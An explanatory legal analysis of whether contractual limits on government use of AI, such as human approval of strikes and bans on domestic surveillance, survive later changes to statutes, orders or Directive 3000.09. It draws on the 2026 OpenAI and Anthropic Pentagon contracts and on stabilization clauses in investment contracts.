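# Locking AI use restrictions into government contracts against future changes in law

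## What it means to lock a restriction against future law

AI companies that sell to governments have begun to write use restrictions into their contracts. A use restriction is a term in which the customer promises not to use an AI system for a stated purpose, or to use it only under a stated condition. Suppose a company licenses a model to a defense ministry for targeting work, on condition that a person approves each strike. When they sign, the ministry's own rules also require this approval. A year later, with two years left on the contract, the minister withdraws those rules. The ministry's officers want to know whether they may now let the model choose and engage targets on its own.

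The answer depends on the wording of the contract and the kind of rule the minister withdrew. It also depends on what the government does next because, unlike an ordinary customer, it can pass laws about the software it buys.

The condition in this example is a human-in-the-loop requirement, which means a person must approve or control a decision, such as the use of force, before it takes effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) distinguishes weapons with a human "in the loop" from two looser arrangements. When a human is "on the loop", operators can watch and halt an engagement. When a human is "out of the loop", the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further intervention.

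The main American rule, Directive 3000.09, is looser than the ministry's rule in the example. It sets policy on autonomy in weapon systems for the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). The January 2023 text, the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to build such systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The approvals cover a type of weapon rather than individual strikes. The Congressional Research Service (2026) says the requirement of human judgment does not mean that a human is in the loop, and its updated *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. A defense official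 gave a different account in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 NOTUS news report, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The policy section of the 2023 text fits the Research Service's reading better. A vendor that wants a person to approve every strike therefore has to ask for more than the directive provides.

### Who can change which rule

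A statute is the hardest public rule to undo. Congress must pass a new one, and either the president must sign it or two-thirds of each house must override a veto. Regulations are the next hardest. An agency writes them under statutory authority, usually after publishing a draft and taking comments, and can amend them the same way. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most federal purchases, is a regulation of this kind.

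A presidential order binds the executive branch within the limits of statute, and a president can sign or revoke one in a day. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, replaced the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum-25 in a single sentence. A department directive is even easier to change. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which cancelled the 2012 version, and no legislator voted on either. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has since required the Secretary to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. This requirement does not let the committees veto a change.

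A contract is not on this ladder. It binds only the parties who signed it. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the procurement scholar Tillipman (2026) counts this limit among the main weaknesses of governing military AI through contracts. A contract also cannot make lawful what a statute forbids. Ordinarily neither side can change it alone, though the US government keeps unusual powers as a customer, such as the right to end a contract for its own convenience.

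A vendor may want a contract term even when a public rule already covers the same conduct, partly because it usually cannot enforce the public rule. A contractual promise at least gives the vendor a right of its own. Trump's memorandum, for example, bars the national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but its closing provisions deny any outside party a right to enforce it in court.

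The other reason is that the policy can now change faster. A little over ten years passed between the November 2012 and January 2023 versions of Directive 3000.09. Trump's memorandum gave the Secretary 90 days to issue an update and ordered a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Secretary in a letter how the department would contain the risks of any revision that curtailed commanders' ability to exercise human judgment over force. The AI company Anthropic's prototype agreement with the Pentagon, signed in July 2025, had a two-year term, according to Tillipman. With annual reviews, a vendor with a contract of that length should expect the department to reopen the directive before the contract ends.

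### Four things later law can do

A later statute, regulation, order or directive can meet a use restriction in four ways:

1. The government loosens the public rule, so that the law permits what the contract forbids.
2. The government forbids its agencies to accept such restrictions, or to honour the ones they have accepted.
3. The government compels the vendor to supply the model without the restriction.
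4. The government tightens the public rule, so that the law forbids more than the contract does.

In the example, the law loosened for the ministry, which is the least dangerous kind of change for a well-drafted term. When the minister withdraws the rule, the officers gain a permission, but nobody has ordered them to use it. Any party may promise to do less than the law allows. A tenant, for example, can agree to keep no dogs in a town where dogs are legal, and the lease stays the same if the town repeals a bylaw on dogs. Governments make this sort of promise whenever they license software for a fixed number of users. Keeping the promise takes no sovereign power away from anyone, because the legislature can still pass any law it likes and the ministry can still build autonomous weapons around another model.

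A contract locks a restriction against future law only if the restriction's own wording defines what is forbidden. A ministry might promise not to engage any target with the model "unless a person has approved that engagement", or it might promise not to do so "where department policy requires a person's approval". If the minister later withdraws the policy, the second promise no longer forbids anything, and the ministry can let the model fire without breaking it. OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon ties its limit on autonomous weapons to law and policy in roughly this way, which is why lawyers have argued over it.

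A defense department may object that any promise about how it uses force gives up part of its command authority, regardless of what the statutes allow. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took something like this position against Anthropic in early 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that Hegseth held that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI products. The objection is weak where several vendors sell comparable models, because a department limited by one license can use another vendor. It is stronger where the department depends on one supplier, because a limit on the product in practice also limits the activity. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend heavily on Anthropic's model, Claude. In his memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and orders the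 agencies to bring in models from several. Dependence does not make a license term a surrender of sovereignty, but it does give a government a motive to do more than loosen its own rules.

One such step is to forbid agencies to accept restrictions, as the Pentagon has done. In January 2026 Hegseth instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. This language lets the government use a system for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the vendor. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, then drafted a similar clause. According to Tillipman, the draft would bar an AI system from refusing a request because of its maker's discretionary policies.

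Orders like these affect new contracts most. An official who may not sign a restriction will not offer one, so the vendor must drop the term or lose the sale. The orders have less effect on existing contracts, because the Secretary's instructions to the department's own staff do not amend its agreements with vendors. To remove a restriction, the department must get the vendor's consent or end the contract. Trump's memorandum requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to terminate contracts with companies that have shown a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with its policies. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, interprets this as covering companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. The memorandum does not say this as directly. Its closest policy is that no company should have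 "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system that the forces depend on. A vendor that controls a technical block plainly has that capability, but one that has only the customer's promise arguably does not. However, another of the listed policies is to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an agency could apply that description to a restriction it wanted to remove.

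Congress could go further than any president or secretary by forbidding agencies to honour restrictions they had already accepted. American courts settled long ago that such a law overrides a contract between private parties. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) describes the case of the Mottleys, a couple who received free lifetime passes from a railroad in 1871 to settle their injury claims. Congress outlawed free passes in 1906, the railroad stopped honouring them, and in 1911 the Supreme Court refused to enforce the bargain. The Court reasoned that people could otherwise use contracts to exempt themselves from future laws. To survive a statute of this kind, an AI use restriction would have to bind Congress itself, which the Mottleys' contract could not do. A more modest lock would let the statute prevail but make the government pay for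 breaking its promise.

Compelled supply is hard for a related reason. A vendor's basic protection is that it can refuse to sell on terms it dislikes, and compulsion removes that protection. According to the same Washington Post report, if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. To guard against this, the state would have to promise not to use one of its public powers against the company, which is different from agreeing to limits on how it uses a product. It is far from clear that a procurement official has the authority to make such a promise, or that a court would hold the state to it.

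Stricter law is the change that causes the least difficulty for a contractual use restriction, since the department must obey it whatever its contracts permit. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved stricter rules in June 2026, in its draft of the annual defense policy bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the human-judgment standard into statute, require that operators be able to intervene in or terminate a system's operation, and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The House version is less detailed and defers more to the Pentagon. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate text was still the committee's.

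The word "lock" is misleading if the law later tightens. A contract that fixed the law as it stood at signing, for every purpose, would still refer to the old, weaker standard after Congress had adopted a stronger one. A vendor that cares about human control wants a floor instead, a promise that still applies if the legal standard loosens but is replaced by the legal standard if that becomes stricter.

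### The precedent in investment contracts

Companies that build mines, pipelines and power stations abroad have dealt with changing law for about a century. They spend their money first, and the host state can then raise taxes or rewrite the rules for a plant that nobody can move. Investors therefore ask for a stabilization clause, a term in their contract with the state that protects them from later changes in its law. Under the strictest form, the freezing clause, only the law in force at signing governs the contract. Milder forms let new law apply and deal with its cost. Howard and Versweyveld infer from the existence of such clauses that a plain reference to "applicable law" does not already mean the law at signing, since nobody would then need to draft one. They also report that the experts they consulted could not recall seeing a freezing clause in government procurement. Most of the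 experience an AI vendor could draw on for contracts meant to outlast a change in law is in mining and energy.

That experience comes from investors, whose aims differ from an AI vendor's. An investor asks for stability to avoid new burdens on itself, such as a higher royalty or a costlier environmental standard, and a law that imposes one harms it directly. An AI vendor asks for a use restriction to limit what the state does, usually to other people. A loosened rule does no harm until the government customer acts on it, so the vendor can often get what it wants without asking the state to keep its law unchanged.

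In other respects, the vendor is asking for more than an investor who wants a fixed tax rate. A state that promises human approval of every strike gives up some freedom in how it fights, which many governments will guard more closely than tax revenue. Money is also a poorer substitute for keeping the promise. An arbitrator can work out what an unlawful royalty cost a mine, but if a ministry lets a model fire without approval, the vendor may have lost no revenue, and the people harmed by the strike are not parties to the contract.

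A vendor's position is closest to that of an investor in a host state when the state compels supply. By ordering the company to deliver the model without its restriction, the state uses public power to place a new burden on the company itself after the bargain. A vendor would need protection against such an order very like what investors have sought from host states.

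## What the 2026 Pentagon contracts say about future law

On 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. The next day it published several of the contract's clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), with answers to questions it expected. One was what happens if the government changes the law or its own policies. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so use of its systems must meet today's standards even if the rules change.

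If OpenAI is right, its contract locks in its use restrictions against future changes in law without a freezing clause. The published wording gives this claim little support on weapons but more on surveillance, where OpenAI and the Pentagon added language on 2 March.

### Static and dynamic references

A contract can refer to an outside rule as it stood on a given date (a static reference) or as it stands when the parties perform the contract (a dynamic reference). If a lease caps the rent at "the rate the city set on 1 January 2026", the cap stays the same when the city raises its rate. If the lease says "the rate the city sets", the cap changes whenever the city changes its rate. Disputes arise because many references have no date, and a court then has to decide which kind the parties meant.

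Howard and Versweyveld argue that in American law an undated reference to "applicable law" or "lawful purposes" is dynamic, meaning that it follows the law as it changes. They rely on the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, and on Supreme Court cases such as Winstar, where a duty to obey "applicable" rules covered rules the government made later. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten, reaches the same conclusion and calls OpenAI's interpretation "highly non-standard". Its writers are anonymous readers of the blog who are not lawyers but consulted an expert in national security law.

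OpenAI's interpretation comes partly from Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships. A user on X asked whether the department took "applicable law" to mean the law at signing or the law at the time of the relevant action. Mulligan answered that "we intended it to mean" the law at signing, which, at least on its face, describes only OpenAI's understanding and not the department's. A court will generally enforce a meaning that both parties shared, even an unusual one, but one party's private intention does not bind the other. A negotiating note in which the Pentagon's lawyers accepted Mulligan's reading would help OpenAI considerably, but OpenAI's post does not include one.

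Howard and Versweyveld's argument from the wording is much stronger than their other arguments. Several of their cases, including the Mottleys', concern laws that made it illegal to keep an old promise, but the department could still keep its promise under a looser rule on autonomous weapons. They also argue that a static reading would constrain Congress, but a promise about one company's software does not do that.

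### The weapons clauses

The first published sentence lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", provided the use fits applicable law, the department's "operational requirements", and "well-established" safety and oversight protocols. These conditions restrict very little. "Applicable law" repeats "lawful", and the department decides what its operations require. Howard and Versweyveld point out that no established protocols exist for this kind of AI, and that it would be hard to argue that the military could not set them itself.

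OpenAI relies on the second sentence for human control. In it, the department promises not to let the system "independently direct autonomous weapons" when "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It makes a similar promise about other high-stakes decisions that need a human decision-maker's approval "under the same authorities". Both promises depend on outside rules, some of which the department writes, and the sentence doesn't tie those rules to the versions in force on a particular date.

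This sentence gives OpenAI some protection against officers who ignore department policy. An officer could use the model in a way that was lawful but broke a department directive, and without the sentence OpenAI would have a weaker basis for complaining of a breach. Howard and Versweyveld therefore go a little too far when they conclude that it adds no significant constraint to "all lawful purposes". Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom they quote, is more exact. He says the department has to follow the law and its own policy but can change that policy "whenever it wants", so the sentence doesn't protect OpenAI against officials who rewrite the policy.

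The third sentence begins "Per DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)", and under it AI for autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "must undergo rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment. This sentence is OpenAI's best evidence for a static reading of the weapons terms. Courts try to avoid treating words in a contract as pointless, and the date has an obvious purpose if the parties wanted to fix the version of the directive. The word "must" also sounds like an obligation.

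Howard and Versweyveld reply that the sentence describes the directive and does not turn it into a promise. The word "per" supports their reading, since it attributes the duty to a document that the department can cancel. The Astral Codex Ten contributors add that if the directive changed, a static reading of the sentence would conflict with the permission for "all lawful purposes", and they do not think that later clauses automatically override this earlier permission. OpenAI could answer that courts often prefer a specific term to a general one when the two conflict.

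Even if OpenAI wins on all of these points, the dated sentence is about testing, and the promise about human control is in the undated sentence before it. The 2023 date could preserve at most a duty to test AI thoroughly before using it in weapons, including weapons that fire without a person's approval.

### What the 2023 directive requires

The human-control sentence has a weakness even if nobody amends Directive 3000.09. It applies where policy "requires human control", but the directive sets the looser standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not always require a human in the loop.

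Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version makes clear what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who decides. The US government has defended the vagueness. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. This is sensible for a ship's missile defences, which may have to fire before a sailor could approve each shot. But that flexibility makes the standard a poor one for a vendor to borrow, because the customer judges its own compliance.

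Other parts of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) are more definite. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after an operator has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Most autonomous weapons need special approval from senior officials, but semi-autonomous weapons do not, and neither do certain supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles by engaging equipment rather than people. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside these exempt categories.

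These rules give OpenAI's human-control sentence some practical effect. If a unit connected a drone cleared only for semi-autonomous use to OpenAI's model so that the drone could choose its own targets, and the senior officials had not approved the change, the unit would be breaking department policy. OpenAI could then plausibly say that the department had broken the contract too. For some weapons, only policy and operating practice keep a person in charge. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone, made by the defense company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack.

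The department can get around even the firmer rules without amending them. Once the senior officials approve a fully autonomous weapon, the directive no longer requires an operator to select its targets. The deputy secretary can also waive most of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense (2023). A statutory provision, U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, now sets notification requirements for waivers. If a contract forbids only what current policy forbids, its restrictions will change with these approvals and waivers as well as with formal amendments to the directive.

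It is also unclear whether the directive covers a language model that is only indirectly involved in using a weapon. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". If officers at headquarters use a model to rank targets for a drone, the department could argue that the drone is the weapon and the model is ordinary software. CSIS argues that the revised directive should treat software that selects targets and directs force as a weapon system in its own right. Under the 2023 text, OpenAI would have to argue that the definition of a weapon system already covers such software.

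### The revision ordered in June

The revision that Trump ordered on 5 June was due by 3 September 2026. In late July, Just Security still described it as pending. It is unconfirmed whether the department met the deadline and, if so, what it changed. Gallego questioned the haste of the revision in a June letter, and asked the department to explain by 26 June how it would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops.

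Such revisions predate Trump's order. When the U.S. Department of Defense announced the 2023 version, it said one reason was its own requirement to reissue and update directives within set periods. Some changes are small. The 2023 text replaced "shall" with "will", for example, and Human Rights Watch noted that "shall" indicates a legal obligation. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change was unintentional and followed the department's style guide.

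A new definition could matter as much as the deletion of a rule. The directive's examples of a "specific target group" include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at such a formation 20 minutes after reconnaissance finds it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks or whether the operator's original selection has lapsed.

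If a revised directive let the drones continue, more weapons could qualify as semi-autonomous and avoid senior review. OpenAI's human-control sentence would then forbid less, even though the contract's wording would be unchanged and the directive would still contain the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment."

### Surveillance and the March amendment

OpenAI's original surveillance terms work much like its weapons terms. When the department handles private information for intelligence purposes, it must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, Executive Order 12333 and certain department directives. The years are part of the statutes' names and do not tie the contract to a particular version. A president can amend Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence gathering, without Congress. The terms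 also forbid "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only "as consistent with these authorities". The contract similarly rules out use for domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military for policing, and other applicable law allow it.

According to the Astral Codex Ten contributors, these authorities already let the government buy personal data from companies and analyse it in bulk, with an exception for certain phone location data. The government can also keep Americans' messages that it picks up while spying on foreigners, and later search them for a particular person. No agency could afford to have people read millions of messages, but an AI system can read all of them. As far as the contributors could tell, nothing in OpenAI's contract stopped the department from using the company's models on purchased data.

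The amendment of 2 March forbids the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals. It also says the department understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through commercially acquired personal information.

The amendment also begins with the words "Consistent with applicable laws", which could undo much of it. If these words limit the ban, the department promises to avoid only the surveillance that the law forbids, and the promise would shrink whenever the law loosened. The words could instead mean that the ban fits with the laws the amendment goes on to list. The amendment's second sentence favours this reading because it covers analysis of purchased data, much of which is lawful today. The ban must therefore have gone further than the law from the beginning, so a later change in the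 law would give no reason to narrow it. This is a better argument for OpenAI than the one in its published answers, because it does not depend on the meaning of "applicable law" staying fixed.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a different gap. If an analyst ran the model over intercepted foreign traffic that happened to contain thousands of Americans' messages, the department could say that it never intended to monitor Americans. The amendment also does not define "surveillance". Astral Codex Ten reports that the government has used "collecting" data to mean searching a database rather than building one, which allowed a Director of National Intelligence to deny under oath that the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans. By interpreting words in this way, the government can narrow a contractual promise without changing any law.

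OpenAI also says the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service, and that serving them would require a new agreement. The quoted text of the amendment does not include this. If it is binding, it should hold up well against changes in the law, because it depends on who the user is and does not refer to any legal standard.

### The prohibitions Anthropic sought

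Anthropic wanted a different kind of term. It refused to extend its work to classified networks unless the contract prohibited domestic spying and autonomous weapons, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. OpenAI describes Anthropic's two red lines more narrowly, as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

A standalone prohibition of this kind specifies the conduct itself, so a ban on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons would mean the same thing even if the department rewrote Directive 3000.09. Astral Codex Ten quotes Anthropic's complaint about "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". This complaint applies to OpenAI's human-control sentence to the extent that the sentence depends on department policy.

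OpenAI maintains that its contract is stronger than Anthropic's original one. It bases much of this claim on technical safeguards and cloud-only deployment, which do not depend on how a court reads "applicable law". These protections may be a good reason to prefer OpenAI's arrangement as a whole, but they do not show that the published clauses would survive a change in policy.

Standalone prohibitions have a drawback for the customer. Astral Codex Ten reports that everyone in the dispute, including Anthropic, accepts that some autonomous weapons will be necessary in future wars. A ban that suits the models of 2026 may look excessive once models become more reliable, and the department would then need the vendor's consent to relax it. The parties could address this by agreeing on an expiry date or a scheduled renegotiation. Tying the ban to department policy would also allow it to change,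 but the department could then change it alone.

### What the released papers add

These readings all rest on extracts that OpenAI chose to publish. In September 2026, the Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents it obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. They cover the prototype deals, worth up to $200 million each, that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, along with later amendments. Many pages are heavily redacted.

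One document, dated 27 February 2026, covers OpenAI's deployment on classified networks. It provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, and has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The Intercept found no such section in the papers released for Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, so it is too early to compare the three companies on this point.

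A second document led to a dispute over what OpenAI had signed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes an amendment numbered P00003, under which OpenAI would refine "Mission Models" for national security work. The amendment defines these as models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom decline a request. A separate paper signed by both sides on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

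OpenAI says that the released text was an earlier draft from the department, that it rejected the "minimal refusal" language, and that the signed version does not contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and then said that it was not final. A Pentagon spokesman has since said that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI, but the signed version had not been released when The Intercept published its report. The 27 February document has a section with the same heading as the disputed passage, but the government redacted all of that section's text.

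OpenAI may be right about its contract as a whole, since parts of it are redacted. Its spokesman Nate Evans told the Intercept that the signed agreement reflects the company's red lines, including "no use of OpenAI technology" to direct autonomous weapons systems. The published sentence includes a condition about what law or policy requires, which Evans's version omits. The signed contract may contain a stronger clause, in the oversight section or elsewhere, or Evans may have been summarising the published sentence loosely. Howard and Versweyveld doubt that OpenAI would hold back its best language, since it presumably published the clauses that most helped its case. Secrecy rules might explain some omissions, but OpenAI was able to publish the operative sentences on weapons and surveillance.

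As Tillipman objected, a contract binds only its parties, and because of the redactions, legislators and the public cannot check what those parties promised. Even the full set of substantive promises might not show which ones prevail, because government contracts often include a clause that ranks their provisions in case of conflict. Such a clause could decide whether "all lawful purposes" prevails over a later restriction.

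### One deletion, four wordings

Suppose the department deletes the human-judgment standard from Directive 3000.09 during a vendor's contract, and no statute or regulation replaces that standard. A unit then wants to use the vendor's model to choose and attack targets without a person's approval. The law of war still applies and prohibits, for example, attacks on civilians. Any further limits under the contract depend on how the parties wrote the restriction.

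| Type of wording | Sample term | What remains after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| General reference to law | "The Department may use the system for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law and policy." | Whatever other law and policy still forbid |
| Recital of the dated directive | "Per Directive 3000.09 (25 January 2023), weapon systems must allow appropriate levels of human judgment." | Probably no more than under the general reference, though the vendor can argue that the old standard survives |
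| Dated text copied in as a promise | "The Department will meet the 2023 standard reproduced in Annex A, regardless of later amendment." | The old standard, with its vague "appropriate levels" |
| Standalone prohibition | "The Department will not use the system to engage a target unless a person has approved that engagement." | The whole promise |

Under the general reference, the unit can go ahead as soon as the deletion takes effect, unless another rule forbids it. The vendor has no grounds for complaint, because the department promised to follow its policy and is doing so.

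The recital in the second row favors the vendor more than the real contract does, since OpenAI's dated sentence covers testing, not human judgment. Even with that recital, the vendor would have to persuade a court that a description of the department's policy was also a promise to keep following it. Meanwhile, the unit could use the model based on the department's own reading. A vendor that wanted certainty could have added the words "the Department will comply with" and "as it stood on that date" before signing.

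The third wording settles which version of the directive applies, but not what that version requires. The department could say that a commander who switches on the system and sets the boundaries of the attack has exercised an appropriate level of judgment, and the copied sentence does not clearly contradict this. Copying the entire directive into an annex would also bring in its exemptions and the deputy secretary's power to waive the review, which would limit the benefit. The directive also refers to other documents, such as the department's AI ethics principles and its cybersecurity instructions. Unless the contract fixes the versions of those too, part of the standard will keep changing. A careful vendor would copy only the duties it wanted and state who decides whether the department has met them.

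The standalone prohibition does not depend on the directive, so the deletion does not affect it. It also requires more than the directive did, so a defense department is likely to resist it. Its weak point is the meaning of "approved that engagement". In Just Security's example, an officer approves an attack on a formation of tanks, and the tanks then scatter. The contract should specify whether that approval covers each tank that the drones later find, or whether someone has to approve again. If the drafters leave this open, the two sides will argue about it whatever happens to the directive. If they adopt the definitions in Directive 3000.09 "as amended", the department can change what counts as approval by revising the directive, and the prohibition again depends on future policy.

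## How stabilization clauses work

American oil companies began writing stabilization clauses into their concessions between the two world wars, after Latin American governments nationalized foreign property. Cameron (2006) writes in *Stabilisation in Investment Contracts and Changes of Rules in Host Countries* that the companies wanted to keep each concession in force for its full term. A clause could not prevent a nationalization, because international law lets a state expropriate foreign property. But it could make the nationalization unlawful, which affected the compensation a tribunal might award.

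Investors later sought protection from less drastic risks, such as higher royalties and new environmental rules. Their banks often insist on a clause, especially when only the project's revenue will repay the loan, according to *Stabilization Clauses and Human Rights* (Shemberg 2008), a study for the World Bank's private-investment arm (the IFC) and a UN special representative. Some governments have never needed to offer one. Oil companies invested in Norway and Britain without a clause because they trusted those governments, and in Saudi Arabia because they were confident of finding oil. The Pentagon is a similarly attractive customer, so an AI vendor that asks it for a stabilization clause is asking for something that governments in a strong position have often declined to give.

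### The main types

A freezing clause fixes a whole body of law as it stood on a particular date, much as a static reference fixes a single rule. For example, a 1975 contract for liquefied gas from Algeria's state company, Sonatrach, applied Algerian law "as in force at the date when this contract is signed". Cameron (2020), in *Stabilization Clauses*, distinguishes a strict version, in which the state promises not to change its law, from a milder one, in which the state may change its law but it and the investor keep applying the old rules to each other as terms of their contract. Some freezing clauses cover every kind of law, while others cover only a few kinds, most often taxes.

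An intangibility clause prevents one party from changing the contract without the other's consent, but it doesn't prevent the state from changing its laws. Yemen and an oil company agreed in 1992 that their contract "may be altered or amended only by the mutual agreement of the Parties". The protection such a clause gives depends on what the contract specifies. If the contract sets a tax rate of 30%, the state needs the company's consent to charge more. If it only requires the company to pay whatever taxes the law imposes, a new statute can raise those taxes without changing the contract.

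Under an economic equilibrium clause, the company obeys the new law and the state offsets the cost. Egypt's 2002 concession with Dover Investments applies this to legal changes that significantly harm the company's economic interest. The parties then have 90 days to negotiate amendments "designed to restore the economic balance thereof which existed on the Effective Date", and if they fail, the dispute can go to arbitration. Other contracts fix the adjustment in advance, or require one without specifying how to reach it. Some specify who pays, such as a 1994 agreement on Caspian oil fields under which Azerbaijan's state oil company "shall indemnify the Contractor" for losses from later government action.

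A hybrid clause also lets the state make the investor whole by exempting it from the new law. Shemberg quotes one that requires the parties to do what is necessary "to completely or partially release the Joint Venture or the Parties" from unfavourable changes, or to reduce the harm in some other way.

States can also put the promise in a statute. Under Chile's petroleum decree-law of 1975, the government records the tax regime in each company's operating contract, where it "shall remain invariable" for the contract's duration. Peru's investment laws let the government sign legal stability agreements with individual investors, usually for ten years, and its 1993 constitution bars the legislature from amending such "contract-laws". Where the constitution gives no such protection, a later legislature can repeal the guarantee. Kazakhstan promised foreign investors ten years of unchanged legal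 conditions in a 1994 law and later repealed it, although a tribunal upheld the guarantee in a dispute over electricity prices.

Drafters then adjust the scope. Governments often exclude health, safety and environmental law. Mozambique did so in a 1998 contract, but promised that new measures in these areas would be reasonable and follow the industry's international standards. Investors like one-way clauses that let them escape tax rises and still benefit from tax cuts. One African mining agreement in Shemberg's study froze the law at signing but let the company choose at any time to come under later law.

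### Who pays when a tax rises

Suppose a mining company makes a profit of $100 million a year in a country that taxes profits at 30%. It pays $30 million and keeps $70 million. The legislature then raises the rate to 40%.

| Clause | Company pays in tax | State gives back | Company keeps | State keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | Nothing | $60 million | $40 million |
| Freezing | $30 million | Nothing | $70 million | $30 million |
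| Economic equilibrium | $40 million | $10 million | $70 million | $30 million |

The freezing and equilibrium clauses leave the company with the same amount, but the state has different obligations under each. Under the freezing clause, the tax office has to charge one company a rate that it no longer offers to anyone else. Under the equilibrium clause, the new rate applies to everybody, and the state returns the $10 million to the company in another way.

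That route affects how much the company gets. If the state pays cash and taxes the payment at the new rate, it must pay about $16.7 million for the company to keep $10 million. If it extends the concession, the company has to wait. Over ten years the higher tax costs the company $100 million, and two extra years of mining at the end would bring in $120 million after tax. But the extra years are worth only about $40 million today at a discount rate of 10% a year, while the ten annual losses are worth about $61 million. When a contract requires the parties to restore the balance but gives no method, they can argue about all of this.

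The result also depends on the clause's terms. If the state owes nothing until losses reach $15 million a year, the company bears the whole $10 million. If a state-owned partner has agreed to cover tax rises from its share of the profit, and that share is only $6 million, the company is still $4 million short. Cameron's 2006 study reports that extra taxes used up the government's share under some contracts in Trinidad and Tobago. If the legislature instead cut the rate to 20%, a two-way clause could require the company to give back $10 million, while a one-way clause would let it keep all $80 million.

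### What makes a clause enforceable

A stabilization clause gives little protection if the state can change the law that makes the clause binding. Investors therefore try to have a different legal system, such as international law, govern the contract. They often fail, since most petroleum contracts still name the host country's law, according to Cameron's 2006 study. When they do, a stabilization clause can help persuade a tribunal that the parties meant to put their contract beyond the reach of domestic legislation. But the company must have checked before signing that the clause appeared enforceable under the host state's law.

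Investors also ask for arbitration abroad, which takes a dispute away from the state's own judges. Courts at the legal seat of the arbitration can set the award aside. A Nigerian court did this after subsidiaries of Esso and Shell won a case against Nigeria's national oil company, although an appeal court later restored part of the award. A company that wins must still collect its money, and sovereign immunity protects much state property from seizure. A well-drafted contract therefore includes a waiver of that immunity.

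Ratification by parliament addresses a separate worry, that the minister who signed had no power to make the promise. Egypt and Ghana routinely seek their legislatures' approval, and Azerbaijan's parliament approved petroleum agreements in the 1990s to give them the status of law. Ratification strengthens the contract against ministers and officials, but a later parliament can still repeal what an earlier one enacted.

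An ordinary US procurement contract lacks most of these supports. American federal law governs it, American courts and agency boards hear disputes, and Congress does not enact it as a statute. Congress has waived the government's immunity by statute, so a contractor can sue for breach of contract, but generally only for money, and Congress could withdraw the waiver. A vendor has more room to negotiate how disputes are resolved in an "other transaction" agreement, which an agency makes outside the ordinary procurement rules.

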